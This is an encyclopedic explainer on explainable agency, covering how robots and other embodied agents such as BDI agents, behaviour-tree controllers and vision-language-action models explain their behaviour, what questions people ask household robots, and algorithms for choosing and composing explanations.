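# Explainable Agency: How Robots and Other Embodied Agents Explain Their Behaviour

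## What does it mean for a robot to explain its behaviour?

Explainable agency is the ability of an autonomous agent, such as a household robot or a driverless car, to tell people what it did, what it was trying to achieve, what it believed, and why it chose one course of action over another. Researchers have worked on versions of this problem since the 1970s. They started with programs that gave medical advice or moved simulated blocks, later studied simulated pilots and soldiers, and now work on robots and vehicles that operate around people.

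Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, describe a person in a kitchen who wants a robot to clear away some used cups and put them in the dishwasher. The cups are on a table, which is nearer to the robot than the dishwasher is, so the person expects the robot to start there. Instead, it goes to the dishwasher and opens the door.

The robot has a good reason, because the dishwasher is closed and the robot cannot open the door while holding cups. But the person cannot see that reason and may wonder whether the robot misunderstood. A few terms help to state the reason. The robot's goal is the result it is working towards, here used cups in the dishwasher. A belief is a statement about the world that its software treats as true, here that the door is closed, and it can be wrong. A plan is a series of steps for reaching the goal, and an action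 is one such step, with preconditions (a free hand) and effects (an open door). These terms do not imply that the robot has an inner life, since a belief in this sense can be a line in a database.

### The 2017 definition

The standard account of explainable agency comes from *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017). It concerns an agent that receives a complex set of objectives, makes its own plans, carries them out over time and adapts them when necessary. Such an agent should keep records of its decisions, summarise its activities in terms people can follow, and answer questions about particular choices. *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) later summarised this as a system's ability to "provide, on request, the reasons for its activities".

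The 2017 paper breaks the task into four abilities. The agent must explain the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it preferred one. The kitchen robot, for example, must be able to explain that going to the table first would have left it in front of a closed door with its hands full. The agent must also report the actions it carried out, in as much detail as the listener wants. One person needs to hear only that the cups are in the dishwasher, while an engineer may want a report of every grasp.

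Plans go wrong, so the agent must explain how events departed from the plan and how it responded. If a cup slips, the robot should be able to explain what it did differently as a result. Langley and colleagues also want the agent to suggest, when asked, what would have been better in hindsight. This is hard because the agent has to reconsider the task using facts it lacked at the time. Finally, it must explain all this in familiar concepts such as beliefs, goals and activities. Its internal representations can be quite different, provided that it can translate them into these concepts.

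To do these things, they argued, an agent needs three components. The first is a representation of its work that includes the options it faced, the criteria it applied and the steps it took. The second is an episodic memory, an organised store of past events, that covers what it considered during planning and what happened during execution. (Building one that spans hours or weeks is a problem in itself.) The third is a way to interpret a question, find the relevant records in that memory and report them intelligibly.

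In 2017 Langley and colleagues knew of no system with all four abilities, though they thought most of the necessary technology existed. An agent could have all four and still explain itself badly, they noted, so they proposed judging explanations by people's ratings of clarity and trust, and by whether people could predict the agent's behaviour afterwards. Prediction looks like the stricter test, since a listener can find an explanation clear and still be unable to predict what the robot will do next.

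Their model case was a robot that completes a military mission with little or no human contact and then answers a supervisor's questions. The person in the kitchen wants an answer while the robot is still moving. The definition covers both cases, but the robot has much less time to answer in the second.

### Why this is not the same as explaining a classifier

Much of the research on explainable AI addresses the narrower task of explaining a single output of a trained model. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar et al., 2019), a review of 62 papers published between 2008 and 2018, calls this data-driven explanation and contrasts it with the goal-driven explanation of agents. When a neural network labels a picture of a tomato as a dog, a data-driven explanation is meant to identify the features of the picture that led to the label. In *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence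 Research and Practice*, editors Tulli and Aha say that work on interpreting learned models typically serves machine learning experts, while explainable agency has to serve a broader group that includes end users.

Both tasks can arise in the same robot. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) equips a home robot with four skills: moving between rooms, speaking, asking people for help and recommending pizza recipes. The robot combines these skills for jobs such as bringing an object from one room to another. A small classifier picks the pizza, and a standard tool called LIME explains the pick by ranking the ingredients by influence. A ranking of inputs does little to explain why the robot failed to bring the coffee. The plan may have left out a step, an obstacle may have blocked the way, the robot may still have been plugged into its charger, or someone it asked for help may have refused.

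Much of the difficulty in explaining a robot's behaviour is that its actions can remove the evidence of why it acted. An embodied agent perceives and acts through a body, real or simulated, in a physical environment. (*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) uses the phrase more loosely, to include on-screen avatars and wearable devices.) As *Physical AI* (2026) emphasises, the agent's actions change the world it observes next, whereas a classifier doesn't change the picture it labels. The kitchen robot took a detour because the dishwasher door was closed. Once it opens the door, inspecting the kitchen won't reveal that reason, so the robot needs a record of what it observed before it acted.

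People, including bystanders, readily attribute beliefs and intentions to robots, and Anjomshoae and colleagues warn that when a robot offers no explanation, people make one up. That explanation may have little to do with the robot's software, and someone who relies on it near a moving robot can get hurt. Most people also don't know what components a robot contains. Love and colleagues note that users ask why the robot did not go to the kitchen, not why its pose estimation failed. The explanation system therefore has to find the responsible component.

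### Earlier systems

Simulated robots answered "why" questions long before anyone spoke of explainable agency. *Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) described a program with a simulated toy robot arm that moved blocks on a table. The page *SHRDLU*, named after the program, includes a sample dialogue in which a person asks why it cleared off a cube and then keeps asking why. The program answers by working up through its goals. It cleared the cube to put it on another one, did that to build a stack, and built the stack because the person had asked it to. It could also say what had been on the cube before it started clearing it.

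Expert systems, which reached conclusions by applying hand-written rules, made explanation a practical concern. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) recounts a ranking of 15 desirable abilities for medical systems that Moore and Swartout reported in 1988. Explaining decisions to physicians ranked first, while never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked fourteenth. But the first generation of expert systems, as Swartout and Moore described them in 1993, explained a conclusion by paraphrasing the rules behind it. These paraphrases gave users too many implementation details and left out why the rules made sense. Swartout and Moore called for better explanations, and the 2017 definition extends their call from systems that give advice to agents that act.

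Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, took a different approach with Debrief, a system for questioning a simulated fighter pilot after a mission. When a user asks why the pilot started using its weapons, Debrief retrieves the situation from episodic memory, disconnects the decision-making software from the flight simulator, and has it make the decision again. Debrief then removes facts one at a time and reruns the decision. If the software chooses a different action, the missing fact mattered. Explaining the weapons decision took seven reruns, two to establish that the enemy aircraft was relevant and five to find which of its properties were. Debrief could also name an action the pilot would have taken in slightly different circumstances, in this case flying closer.

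Debrief handled 66 types of event. US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried it found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour, although these were early trials meant to guide development. The pilots also repeatedly wanted to question the explanations, so Johnson added a way to ask about beliefs. Debrief could still miss a reason when that reason was the absence of something.

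Ten years later, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) described a US Army training game in which an officer commands about 120 simulated soldiers. While replaying a mission, the officer can click on a soldier and pick a question from a menu, such as what the platoon's mission is or how much ammunition it has left. The software answers by filling in sentence templates from a log that can run to tens of thousands of records. Langley and colleagues credited both this system and Debrief with handling counterfactual queries, but van Lent and colleagues state that their system does not run "what if" simulations.

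It also could not explain why soldiers should secure a building's perimeter before assaulting it, because the developers had programmed the order of the steps but not the reason for it. At one stage they offered explanations for smaller units, then withdrew them, partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Revealing those mismatches was awkward for a training tool, but it suggests that the explanations worked.

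Langley considered both military systems limited because they explained only how an agent applied knowledge supplied in advance. They did not cover plans the agent had made itself, and they could not explain why one activity was preferable to another.

### What decides the robot's next action

The reasons available for an explanation depend on the controller, the software that selects the robot's actions. Several kinds are in use.

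A planner searches for a series of actions that leads from the current situation to the goal. It reasons about the actions' preconditions and effects, as does the planning component of *CEAA* (2026), an architecture for embodied agents. For example, a robot needs a free hand to open the dishwasher, so it has to do that before picking up the cups.

A BDI agent has explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). In the version that Wang and colleagues use, a programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a condition and a list of steps. When the event occurs and the agent's beliefs satisfy the condition, the agent adopts the plan as an intention.

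A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in a branching structure, and the robot checks it repeatedly from the root. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes the two basic types of branching point. A sequence succeeds only if all its parts succeed in order, while a fallback tries one option after another until one succeeds. For example, a small fallback might check whether a door is open and, if it isn't, open it.

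A learned policy is a rule, often a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Training produces the rule, so no programmer writes code for handling closed doors. The information that leads the robot to the dishwasher may be spread across a very large number of numerical weights, and the policy does not have to store a goal or a list of rejected alternatives.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. The field is growing rapidly, according to *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Some VLAs also write text about the scene and their plan before they output an action, which researchers call embodied chain-of-thought. There are also VLAs for driving. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*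 (2026) distinguishes designs in which the language component guides a separate driving policy from designs in which one system produces both the words and the route.

The last kind is a language model that calls robot tools. The model chooses which ready-made skill to run next, and the skill controls the robot's movements. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) surveys the forms the model's plan can take, which are ordinary language, a program or a series of skill calls. In *Being-0* (2025), a humanoid robot makes coffee this way. Its model writes that the cup is in the robot's hand and the machine is in view, and then selects an action.

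Real robots often combine different kinds of software. The home robot in *HEXAR* has a planner, a pizza classifier and a hand-built routine for asking people for help, so two questions with the same wording may need answers based on quite different software.

### Questions, answers and true answers

The person in the kitchen wants to know why the robot went to the dishwasher instead of the table, not the whole history of its trip. This is a contrastive question, of the form "why A and not B?", where A is what happened (the fact) and B is what the person expected (the foil). Love and colleagues require that the fact and the foil concern the same thing, here the robot's first destination, and that they cannot both be true.

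When someone asks a robot why it did one thing rather than another (the foil), a natural reply is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the robot to act otherwise. For example, the robot might say that it would have gone to the table first if the door had been open. In one formal version, an explanation is a pair ⟨R, C⟩. R contains true statements that account for what the robot did. C contains pairs (J, K), where J is a change that contradicts one of the statements in R, and K is a consequence of J that implies the foil.

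Their example is a robot that runs a memory exercise. It shows the user a sequence of symbols, receives a wrong answer and ends the task. A caregiver asks why it did not repeat the sequence. The reason in R is that the user's estimated frustration was 0.8. J is a frustration level of 0.7 or lower, and K is the decision to repeat. This kind of answer is useful because someone can check it by setting the frustration level to 0.7 and running the decision again.

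Explanations need checking because they can be plausible without being faithful. An explanation is faithful if it states the factors that actually produced the behaviour, and plausible if it sounds right to the listener. If the kitchen robot said it had gone to see whether there was room for the cups, most people would accept this false explanation. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, called for fidelity. They wanted the program to build its explanations from the same knowledge it used to solve problems, because text written in advance goes out of date as the program changes.

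Langley argued that only genuine insight into why an agent acted should count as an explanation, not a plausible story told afterwards. He concluded that opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice". Robotics has since moved heavily towards such policies, some of which now produce fluent text as they work. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, therefore separate functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chooses its actions. A VLA could write a sensible sentence about a closed dishwasher door and perform better for having written it, even if it moved for some other reason.

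## What do people want to know about a robot's behaviour, and when?

A robot's explanation can be faithful and still not help the listener if it answers a question they didn't have. To find out what people do want to know, roboticists first drew on psychological research on how people explain one another's behaviour. More recently, they have shown people robots at work and collected the questions they asked. The two lines of research don't fully agree.

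### How people explain what others do

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by what someone believes and wants. Much of the work on robots relies on the account in *Folk Theory of Mind* (Malle, 2005). People first sort behaviour into intentional and unintentional. They treat an action as intentional if the person wanted an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended to act, had the necessary skill and was aware of what they were doing. For unintentional behaviour, people simply give a cause, such as a wet floor when someone slips.

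People usually explain an intentional action by giving a reason, meaning a belief or desire on which the agent decided to act. One student in Malle's research said she had chosen psychology because she wanted to go to graduate school in counselling and thought a psychology degree was the right background. Reasons make up about 80% of people's explanations of intentional actions.

Sometimes people explain what led the agent to have those reasons, which Malle calls the causal history of reasons. Knobe and Malle give the example of Jessie, who punishes her son for breaking a window. The broken window is her reason. Someone might also say that she punished him because she is a tyrant. That could be true, but Jessie did not think "I am a tyrant" and conclude that she should punish him. People can also explain how an action succeeded, for example by saying that a basketball player hit her free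 throws because she had practised all week.

The kitchen robot's reasons are its goal of loading the cups and its belief that the dishwasher door is closed. The causal history would include the programmer who wrote the plan or, for a learned policy, the training examples. An engineer may well want that history, but the person waiting for the robot to load the cups probably wants the reasons.

In Malle's account, reasons are also subjective. "She thought she was late" explains why someone rushed off even if she had plenty of time. Similarly, if the robot wrongly believes that the door is closed, that belief explains its detour. Because listeners assume that an agent's reasons fit together, a speaker can mention one and leave them to infer the rest. The robot can say "the door was closed" without adding that it wants to put cups in the dishwasher.

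### Applying the account to robots

De Graaf and Malle argued in 2017 that robots and other autonomous systems should explain themselves using the concepts people apply to human behaviour. As Miller summarises the argument in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, so they will expect explanations of this kind.

De Graaf and Malle followed this in 2019 with a study of how people explain what robots do. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite it among the evidence that people spontaneously use folk psychology for robots as they do for humans. People also do this for machines without faces. For *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), researchers asked 54 people to explain what self-driving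 vehicles did in 14 scenarios, and found that they explained the driving by its purpose.

Thellman and de Graaf infer that people will be comfortable when a robot describes itself in the same language people use to describe it. This is plausible, but people might describe a robot as wanting something and still dislike hearing the robot say so.

In a review of the social sciences, Miller added that everyday explanations are contrastive and selective. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, though they often leave the alternative unstated, and they expect to hear only one or two of the many causes. Thellman and de Graaf similarly argue that nobody wants a full account of every belief, goal, sub-goal and rejected action that a robot tracked.

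The contrast in a question helps the robot choose which cause to mention. The kitchen robot went to the dishwasher because the cups were dirty, someone asked it to, its battery had charge and the door was closed. The first three causes would equally explain a trip to the table. Only the closed door explains why it went to the dishwasher instead of the table, so the robot should mention the door.

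### What people ask household robots

All of this concerns answers to "why" questions. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, checked how often people ask them. They showed each of 100 people recruited online a selection from 15 videos and 7 written scenarios. The videos, which averaged 35 seconds, came from public demonstrations of robots doing tasks such as cooking, folding laundry and tidying bedrooms. The written scenarios were reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out, and a few included a failure such as a broken plate.

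Participants wrote down questions they would want to ask the robot and rated how important it was that a robot could answer them. The researchers removed 144 entries, mostly commands phrased as questions, and sorted the remaining 1,893 questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories.

| Category | Share of questions | What one participant wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details | 21.4% | What temperature the robot cooked the food at |
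| Capabilities | 12.6% | Whether it could work faster |
| Performance | 10.7% | Whether the food was cooked enough to be safe |
| Why | 9.8% | Why it put the eggs in the fridge |
| State of the environment | 8.1% | Whether any food had expired |
| Time | 6.5% | How long it took to tidy the room |
| How it knew | 6.4% | How it tells clean dishes from dirty ones |
| Mental state | 6.2% | What it believes cleaning a room involves |
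| Potential issues | 6.1% | What happens if it drops a piece of clothing |
| How it decided | 5.4% | How it chose where each toy should go |
| Future actions | 4.3% | Whether it will dry the dishes after washing them |
| Technical details | 2.7% | How it sees the objects around it |

Fewer than one in ten questions were "why" questions, even though the instructions were to ask questions that would require the robot to explain itself. Of these "why" questions, 28% included an alternative, such as another fruit the robot could have packed instead of an orange. Miller's work suggests that many of the others had an unstated alternative. Wachowiak and colleagues propose that a robot could guess it by checking what other fruit was on the table.

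Some of the "why" questions don't fit the belief-and-desire model. In 26 of the 190, people asked why the robot had failed or been unable to do something, and one person asked why it bumped into the bed. In Malle's terms a bump is unintentional, so the answer should be a cause, perhaps a blind spot in the robot's sensors. If the robot gave a goal instead, it would imply that it had bumped into the bed on purpose. Thellman and de Graaf therefore want robots to be able to tell their own intentional actions from accidents.

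People's questions also depended on what they had already seen. Execution details made up 36% of the questions about written reports but only 16% of those about videos, where people could see the details. Someone who comes home to a finished job is much like the readers of the reports. A person working beside the robot is closer to the viewers, who asked more about the robot's abilities and mental state.

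Participants' questions also varied with their experience of robots. The 76 who rated their experience as low devoted 23.3% of their questions to execution details and 9.8% to the state of the environment, compared with 15.7% and 3.1% for the 24 more experienced participants. The experienced group asked more about potential issues and about how the robot made decisions. Wachowiak and colleagues give no significance test for these differences, and 24 people is a small group, so the percentages could easily shift in another sample. But the pattern makes sense, since people who know little about robots may first want to establish what happened.

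### Has the field been answering the wrong question?

Participants rated "why" questions second lowest in importance, although the research field centres on them. On a scale from 1 to 5, these questions had an estimated average of 3.58, just above questions about the robot's mental state at 3.53. Questions about potential issues, which cover difficult hypothetical cases and how the robot makes sure it acts correctly, rated highest at 4.01.

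These results show that a robot that could answer only "why" questions would disappoint its owner most of the time. The other questions need different information. To say whether any food has expired, the robot must have recorded things that may have had nothing to do with its task. To say whether it can also wash the dishes, it needs a list of its abilities or a way to predict them. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without such information may make up the answers.

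Questions in the top-rated category are especially hard to answer because a robot that has never dropped a shirt has no record of what happens when it does. The robot or its developers must work out what it would do. Johnson's Debrief did something similar, but for decisions the simulated pilot had already made.

I would be wrong to read the ratings as a verdict against "why", though.

Every category averaged above 3.5, and the gap between the top category and "why" was 0.43 points, less than the typical variation in how generously individuals rated their questions (0.58). The results also depend on where the boundaries between categories are drawn. "How did you decide?" and "how did you know?" also ask for the grounds of a robot's behaviour, and together with "why" they account for 21.6% of the questions, about as many as execution details. A single annotator drew the boundaries, and a second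 annotator agreed on 79% of a sample of 96 questions.

People rated "how did you know?" questions significantly more important than "why" questions. In terms of beliefs and goals, they wanted to know where the robot's beliefs came from. For example, someone about to eat a robot-cooked meal has good reason to ask how the robot knew the chicken was done.

The videos may also have given people little reason to ask "why". According to Malle, people wonder why something happened only if they are aware of it, do not already have an explanation, and would find one useful. A clip of a robot folding a T-shirt does not meet the second condition, since viewers already know why a household robot folds laundry. Wachowiak and colleagues say they would like to add videos of robots making errors or violating social norms. Their earlier work had linked demand for explanations to errors, uncertainty and other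 unexpected events.

### Surprise

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of surprise directly, in the survey that the kitchen example comes from. They showed 33 people a still image of a robot in a kitchen and described six scenarios in which the robot did something unexpected during a household task. Each person answered at least three scenarios, which produced 120 responses. For each scenario, people rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

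Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean that people were 3.3 times as likely to want an explanation. If the model coded surprise from 1 to 5, about 42% of people who were not at all surprised would want an explanation, rising to about 71% one point higher and about 89% at the middle of the scale. On these figures, surprise matters a great deal, but a robot that stayed silent whenever its behaviour was unsurprising would still frustrate many people.

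The interval is probably too narrow, because several responses came from the same person, and someone who likes explanations will tend to ask for one in every scenario. The published model has no term for the individual, whereas Wachowiak and colleagues adjusted their importance ratings for differences between participants. Some of the 33 participants chose how many scenarios to answer, so the keenest may have contributed the most data. All 33 came from academic institutions, and 70% were aged 25 to 34.

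Reading about a robot also differs from standing next to one. In a real kitchen, the person could wait three seconds and see the dishwasher door open, which might answer the question, or they might be busy and miss the detour. The survey supports the claim that surprise increases the demand for explanations, but designers shouldn't code the number 3.30 into a robot's software.

### What a useful answer contains

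The same participants rated six possible explanations of each unexpected action, from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors plus a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Extensive current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Extensive current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal alone | 1.59 |
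| The action alone | 1.53 |

Key contextual factors are the facts on which the robot's current plan depends, such as the closed door. They scored higher than a longer list of the robot's beliefs, which fits Miller's point about selection. Wang and colleagues do not report significance tests for these comparisons, so the small difference between the top two rows is weak evidence that one redundant action does any harm. The drop to the bottom two rows is much too large to dismiss for that reason. Wang and colleagues then designed algorithms that pick out surprising actions and the relevant factors.

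A larger survey suggests that robots should mention their goals. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) asked 468 people in the UK to rate explanations of 28 actions by a household robot. Each person saw seven explanations that gave a goal, seven that gave a belief, seven that gave both and seven that only restated the action. The median score for each type, out of 49, was 42 for goal and belief together, 38 for belief alone, 36 for goal alone and 20 for the restated action. The difference between belief alone and goal alone was not statistically significant.

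Goals probably did so much better here partly because the user had given no instruction that made them obvious. Kopecka and colleagues used actions such as preparing a meal, whereas in the kitchen scenario the person has just given the robot its goal, so hearing it again adds nothing. Kopecka and colleagues note that people can often infer a goal from the action and its setting, while beliefs are harder to guess. The format probably played a part too. Wang and colleagues had people rate all six explanations of the same action, which invites comparison, and a goal alone looks weak next to the fact that resolves the puzzle. In the larger survey, each action came with a single explanation on its own page.

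The two surveys are compatible if a useful explanation tells listeners what they don't already know. Someone who gave the order needs to hear about the closed door, while a housemate who walks in halfway through may also need to hear about the cups. Both surveys measured how useful people thought an explanation was, not whether it improved their understanding or trust.

### Human-like robots and the language of minds

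A robot's looks might also affect the explanation people expect. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots. On a standard 100-point measure of human-like appearance, Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has an arm with a gripper, scores about 10, the humanoid Nao scores 46, and Nadine, which closely resembles a woman, scores 97. Each participant read about ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect from that robot for each one, giving 1,800 explanations in all.

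Most of the explanations referred to capacities that the researchers classed as mental, chiefly thinking, perceiving and wanting. These made up 64% of explanations for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation with human-like appearance was statistically significant but weak, at 0.176. People expected the Toyota robot to mention scanning or sensors more often than the other two. Only four explanations mentioned feelings, and only two mentioned a choice between alternatives.

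The high baseline is more striking than the effect of appearance, but it depends on a broad definition of a mental explanation. Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" because the robot must have perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" because it expresses a desire. Neither sentence mentions a mind, and a person could write either one about a machine they consider mindless.

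The effect of appearance needs confirmation. The study was exploratory and tested many correlations without correcting for their number. It used only one robot at each level, so some other feature of Nadine or the Toyota robot could have caused the effect. It also measured what people expected to hear, which may differ from what they would prefer.

A more basic objection is that a robot that talks about what it believes and wants may encourage people to credit it with a mind it doesn't have. People already overestimate robots in this way. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a human tried to trick a Pepper robot by moving a ball while it looked away, and 19% explained the robot's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that the human was deceiving it. Robots arguably have no working model of people's thoughts, so these participants expected more of Pepper than it could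 do. They were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task.

That experiment shows that people over-attribute, but it did not test whether the robot's own choice of words makes the problem worse. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that people can describe a robot in terms of beliefs and desires without thinking it really has them. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of treating a system the intentional stance. According to Datteri, few studies of human-robot interaction have set out to measure whether people believe robots have minds.

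Some people may still object to robots talking about their beliefs, preferences and emotions. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a survey by the UK AI Security Institute in which 61% of participants thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions and 19% thought it acceptable. Opinion was more divided on beliefs and preferences, but leaned towards unacceptable. The participants were judging chatbots, though, and a robot that says it believes a door is closed claims less than a chatbot that says it is sad. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt the assumption that people will be comfortable with robots that use the full vocabulary of folk psychology.

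Explanations can provide much of the benefit without words for mental states. For example, "The door was closed" gives the kitchen robot's reason without mentioning what it believed. "I believed the door was closed" becomes useful when the door was actually open, because it tells the listener that the robot acted on a mistake. Kopecka and Such suggest using less human-like explanations where people are likely to overestimate what a robot can perceive or understand. A robot like Nadine might then say that its camera misread the door's position.

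## How does an agent with explicit goals and beliefs construct an explanation?

People in the kitchen survey wanted to hear the few facts that the robot's plan depended on. When a programmer has written a robot's goals, beliefs and plans explicitly, its software already contains those facts, and an explanation algorithm has to find them and leave out everything else.

### Plans within plans

Wang and colleagues define a BDI plan as having a trigger, a context condition that the agent's beliefs must satisfy, and a body of steps. A step can itself be a plan, so intentions can nest. The kitchen robot adopts a parent plan called storeUsedCup, which includes a smaller plan called openDishwasherIfNeeded. The smaller plan applies only if the robot believes the dishwasher door is closed. In its steps, the robot goes to the dishwasher and opens the door.

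This nesting means one action can depend on conditions at several levels. For example, the robot drives to the dishwasher because the door is closed, but the door is relevant only because the robot is storing cups.

### Deciding when to explain

Wang and colleagues' first algorithm determines whether an action needs an explanation. For each action *a*, the robot stores a set N(*a*) of the actions a person would expect next. If the robot opens a door, for example, a person would expect it to go through. When the robot adopts a plan, the algorithm checks whether each action is in the set for the previous action. If it isn't, the algorithm triggers an explanation and adds the action to that set, so the same pair of actions will count as expected in future.

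A designer can fill these sets in advance with actions that usually go together. If the sets start empty, the robot explains every new pair of actions once. The robot can also keep separate sets for different people, since the person who ordered the cleaning knows why the robot is heading for the kitchen and a housemate may not.

Suppose the kitchen robot has just left its charger, and the only action in the expected set is going to the table. If the robot goes to the dishwasher instead, it should explain why to the person.

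The published pseudocode would probably miss this case because it compares only actions within the same plan. The trip appears to be the first step of openDishwasherIfNeeded, so that plan has no earlier action to compare it with. A working version has to compare the trip with the robot's last action, whichever plan that action came from, as the paper's overview of the method describes.

A more basic weakness is that the sets ignore circumstances. Once the robot has explained a trip to the dishwasher, it will treat that trip as expected. If it goes there again next week because it detected a leak, it will say nothing, although the person has more reason to want an explanation than before.

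### Deciding what to say

The second algorithm collects the context conditions from the hierarchy of intentions into a set, written Γ. It then searches forward through the current plan for the first action that changes one of those conditions. It returns Γ and the actions up to that point.

For the trip to the dishwasher, Γ includes the closed door. Driving there leaves the door closed, but the next action opens it, so the algorithm stops. In words, the explanation is that the dishwasher door is closed and the robot is going there to open it.

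This works only if Γ includes the current plan's condition as well as its parents' conditions. Wang and colleagues' description includes it, but their formal definition covers only the parents. Taken literally, the definition would leave out the closed door, which is the main point of the explanation.

The explanation is also incomplete. The closed door explains why the robot must open the dishwasher at some point, but not why it does so before collecting the cups. It does so because it can't open the door with its hands full. One of the sample explanations in the survey mentioned this, but the algorithm might miss it, because it collects only the context conditions of plans, and in the formal model a free hand would naturally be a precondition of the action of opening the door.

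A programmer could fix this by adding the requirement for a free hand to the plan's context condition or by making the algorithm collect preconditions too. The robot could then give the person a complete answer: "The dishwasher is closed, and I cannot open the door while holding cups."

Wang and colleagues implemented both algorithms in Jason, a platform for programming BDI agents, and ran them in a simulated household. They have not yet tested the algorithms on a physical robot or asked people to judge the explanations.

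### Using the question to shorten the answer

These algorithms are for a robot that volunteers explanations. When a person asks a contrastive question, the foil (the alternative they are asking about) gives the robot more information. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the foil as a filter.

Winikoff represents the agent's program as a tree. A goal branches either into steps the agent must complete or into alternatives it chooses between, and the actions are at the ends of the branches. An explanation can contain desires, beliefs and valuings. A valuing is a preference for one option over another. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, had already applied valuings to BDI agents.

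In the running example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, better coffee from its colleague Ann if she is in her office, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee.

If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card, the full explanation has six parts. The agent wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation is only that it had its own card and preferred to use it.

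The filter removes goals that the fact and the foil share, since both cards would have led to kitchen coffee. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the person would have asked about an earlier action if that had been the surprising one. The remaining reasons concern the point where the two options diverge. If the person doesn't name a foil, the algorithm finds the valid alternatives and combines the answers for all of them, which makes the explanation longer.

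Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and found that naming a foil shortened explanations significantly, and a human study gave some evidence that people prefer contrastive answers. But the valuings add little information, because if two options were available, the basic algorithm simply infers that the agent preferred the one it picked. "I preferred my own card" therefore adds little to "I used my own card". Winikoff notes that a programmer can add information about what each option is good or bad for, which would let the agent explain the preference.

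### Finding the event that ruled out the alternative

If a robot explains an action by citing a belief such as "there was no beer in the fridge", the person may ask when it found out. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari answer contrastive questions ("Why A rather than B?") by looking for the logged event that made B impossible.

One of their examples is a household robot that orders beer online when its owner expected it to fetch one from the fridge. Ex-Plan finds the plan that produced the order, then searches the plan library for a plan that includes fetching a beer. If there are several, it chooses the one whose trigger and conditions are most like those of the plan the robot followed. It then looks for conditions that the foil plan has and the actual plan lacks:

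Δ = Pre(foil plan) \ Pre(actual plan)

Here Pre is the set of a plan's trigger and context conditions, and the backslash removes from the first set everything that is also in the second. The important difference is that fetching requires beer in the fridge. Ex-Plan searches backwards through the log and finds that, on reaching the fridge, the robot dropped its belief that beer was available. It returns that event, followed by the choice of plan and the order.

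Davies and Esfandiari also tested Ex-Plan on a cleaning robot and a simulated self-driving vehicle. The cleaning robot's answer was informative. It said that it skipped the dining room after learning that there was heavy foot traffic there. The vehicle's answer was less informative. The vehicle had turned left instead of right because of a traffic report, but Ex-Plan cited the removal of the vehicle's belief that it should turn right. In effect, this would tell a passenger that the vehicle turned left because it no longer intended to turn right. Ex-Plan would need to extend its answer further back to reach the traffic report, which it can do if the log links events to the plans that caused them.

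A passenger could also find this out by asking another question. In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2022) treat explanation as an exchange in which the person and the agent gradually reveal their versions of events. Davies and Esfandiari object that the person may have to ask many questions before reaching the event that mattered.

All these methods start from the agent's beliefs. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) pairs a BDI agent with a separate component that answers an operator's questions, and relies on other software to process the raw sensor data before it reaches the agent. The question-answering component uses the record of which events trigger which plans. That record can explain why a belief that a door was closed led to a detour, but not how the robot knew the door was closed. People in Wachowiak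 and colleagues' study considered questions about how a robot knows something more important than "why" questions.

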